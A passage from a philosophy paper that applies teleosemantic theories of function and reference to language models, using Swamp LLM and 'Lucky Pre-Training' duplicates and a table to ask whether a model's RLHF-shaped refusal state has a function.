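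Shea offers a way to avoid this result. A behaviour that someone picks up by imitation can still have a function if cultural evolution stabilised it in the group they learned it from. The new model might similarly inherit the function of repairing programs, since the experts had that behaviour only because it had worked.

This reply makes proposition (2) harder to defend. Chess players also teach openings because they have won games, and a base model learns those openings from the players' books. If imitation can transmit directive functions from expert models, it is hard to see why it could never transmit them from people. A defender of (2) could point out that pretraining copies blunders as faithfully as good moves, but the new model copies the expert models' faults too, so the difference seems to be one of degree. Reward has plausibly shaped the expert models' behaviour much more thoroughly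 than success has shaped what people write, but that only makes inheritance from text less common.

### Two duplicates

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment called Swamp LLM to show what history contributes. An untrained model's random parameters happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. They hold that its states refer to nothing. When it answers "Canberra", it is right only by chance, and nothing in its past makes one answer a success and another a failure. Even a brief period of fine-tuning would, in their view, begin to change this. Shea likewise thinks that a monkey created by chance that reaches for grapes would soon acquire functions, because its reaching would get it food. A monkey that reaches to the right of the grapes would gain nothing, so its reaching would not acquire a function in this way.

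In Lucky Pre-Training, the duplicate has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, and it again has the fully trained model's parameters by coincidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that it has whatever reference pretraining can provide. If a state in the original model gets its reference from preference training, the same state in the duplicate refers to nothing.

The table applies each view to a state that leads all three models to refuse dangerous requests. In the original model, RLHF strengthened this state because the refusals scored well. "Directive" is used here in the weaker sense, which doesn't require flexibility.

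| What confers functions | Original model | Swamp LLM | Lucky Pre-Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gradient-based training | Function: yes. Direction: directive | Function: none. Direction: none | Function: only if the state helped to predict text. Direction: descriptive |
| Only training with a world-involving standard | Function: yes, if the ratings depended on real dangers. Direction: left open | Function: none. Direction: none | Function: none, unless pretraining can meet the standard. Direction: left open |
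| Learning from a prompt as well as training | Function: as in the first row, with temporary additions. Direction: directive | Function: none until a prompt supplies one. Direction: directive only after feedback on its own replies | Function: as in the first row, with temporary additions. Direction: descriptive, or directive after such feedback |
| Deployment | Function: yes, if developers kept the model for its refusals. Direction: directive | Function: none until developers keep it for its refusals. Direction: then directive | Function: none until developers keep it for its refusals. Direction: then directive |
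| People's intentions | Function: yes, if people want it to refuse. Direction: directive | Function: the same, once people deploy or use it. Direction: directive |
| Present structure and dispositions | Function: whatever role the state now plays. Direction: depends on that role | The same as the original | The same as the original |

All three models would give the same probabilities for any prompt, so the differences in the first two rows don't affect what the models do. Supporters of the historical views can accept this, because they want to explain why a model has a state and what counts as its going wrong. Chance is the only explanation for why Swamp LLM has the states it does.

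Lucky Pre-Training is also less far-fetched than it sounds. The base version of Llama that Du and colleagues tested already refused about a fifth of harmful requests, and a base model could learn to refuse far more often from text that contained many chatbot conversations. Pretraining would then have kept the state because it predicted refusals, not by coincidence, so on the first view the state would be an expectation, however much it resembled the state in a model trained with RLHF.

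A little fine-tuning would not always give Swamp LLM functions. Suppose the original always refuses a certain request, and developers try to reinforce the same refusal in the duplicate. The duplicate would already refuse every time, so, as in Søgaard's case, every attempt would earn the same reward and nothing would change. Its refusal state would therefore gain no function from that training.
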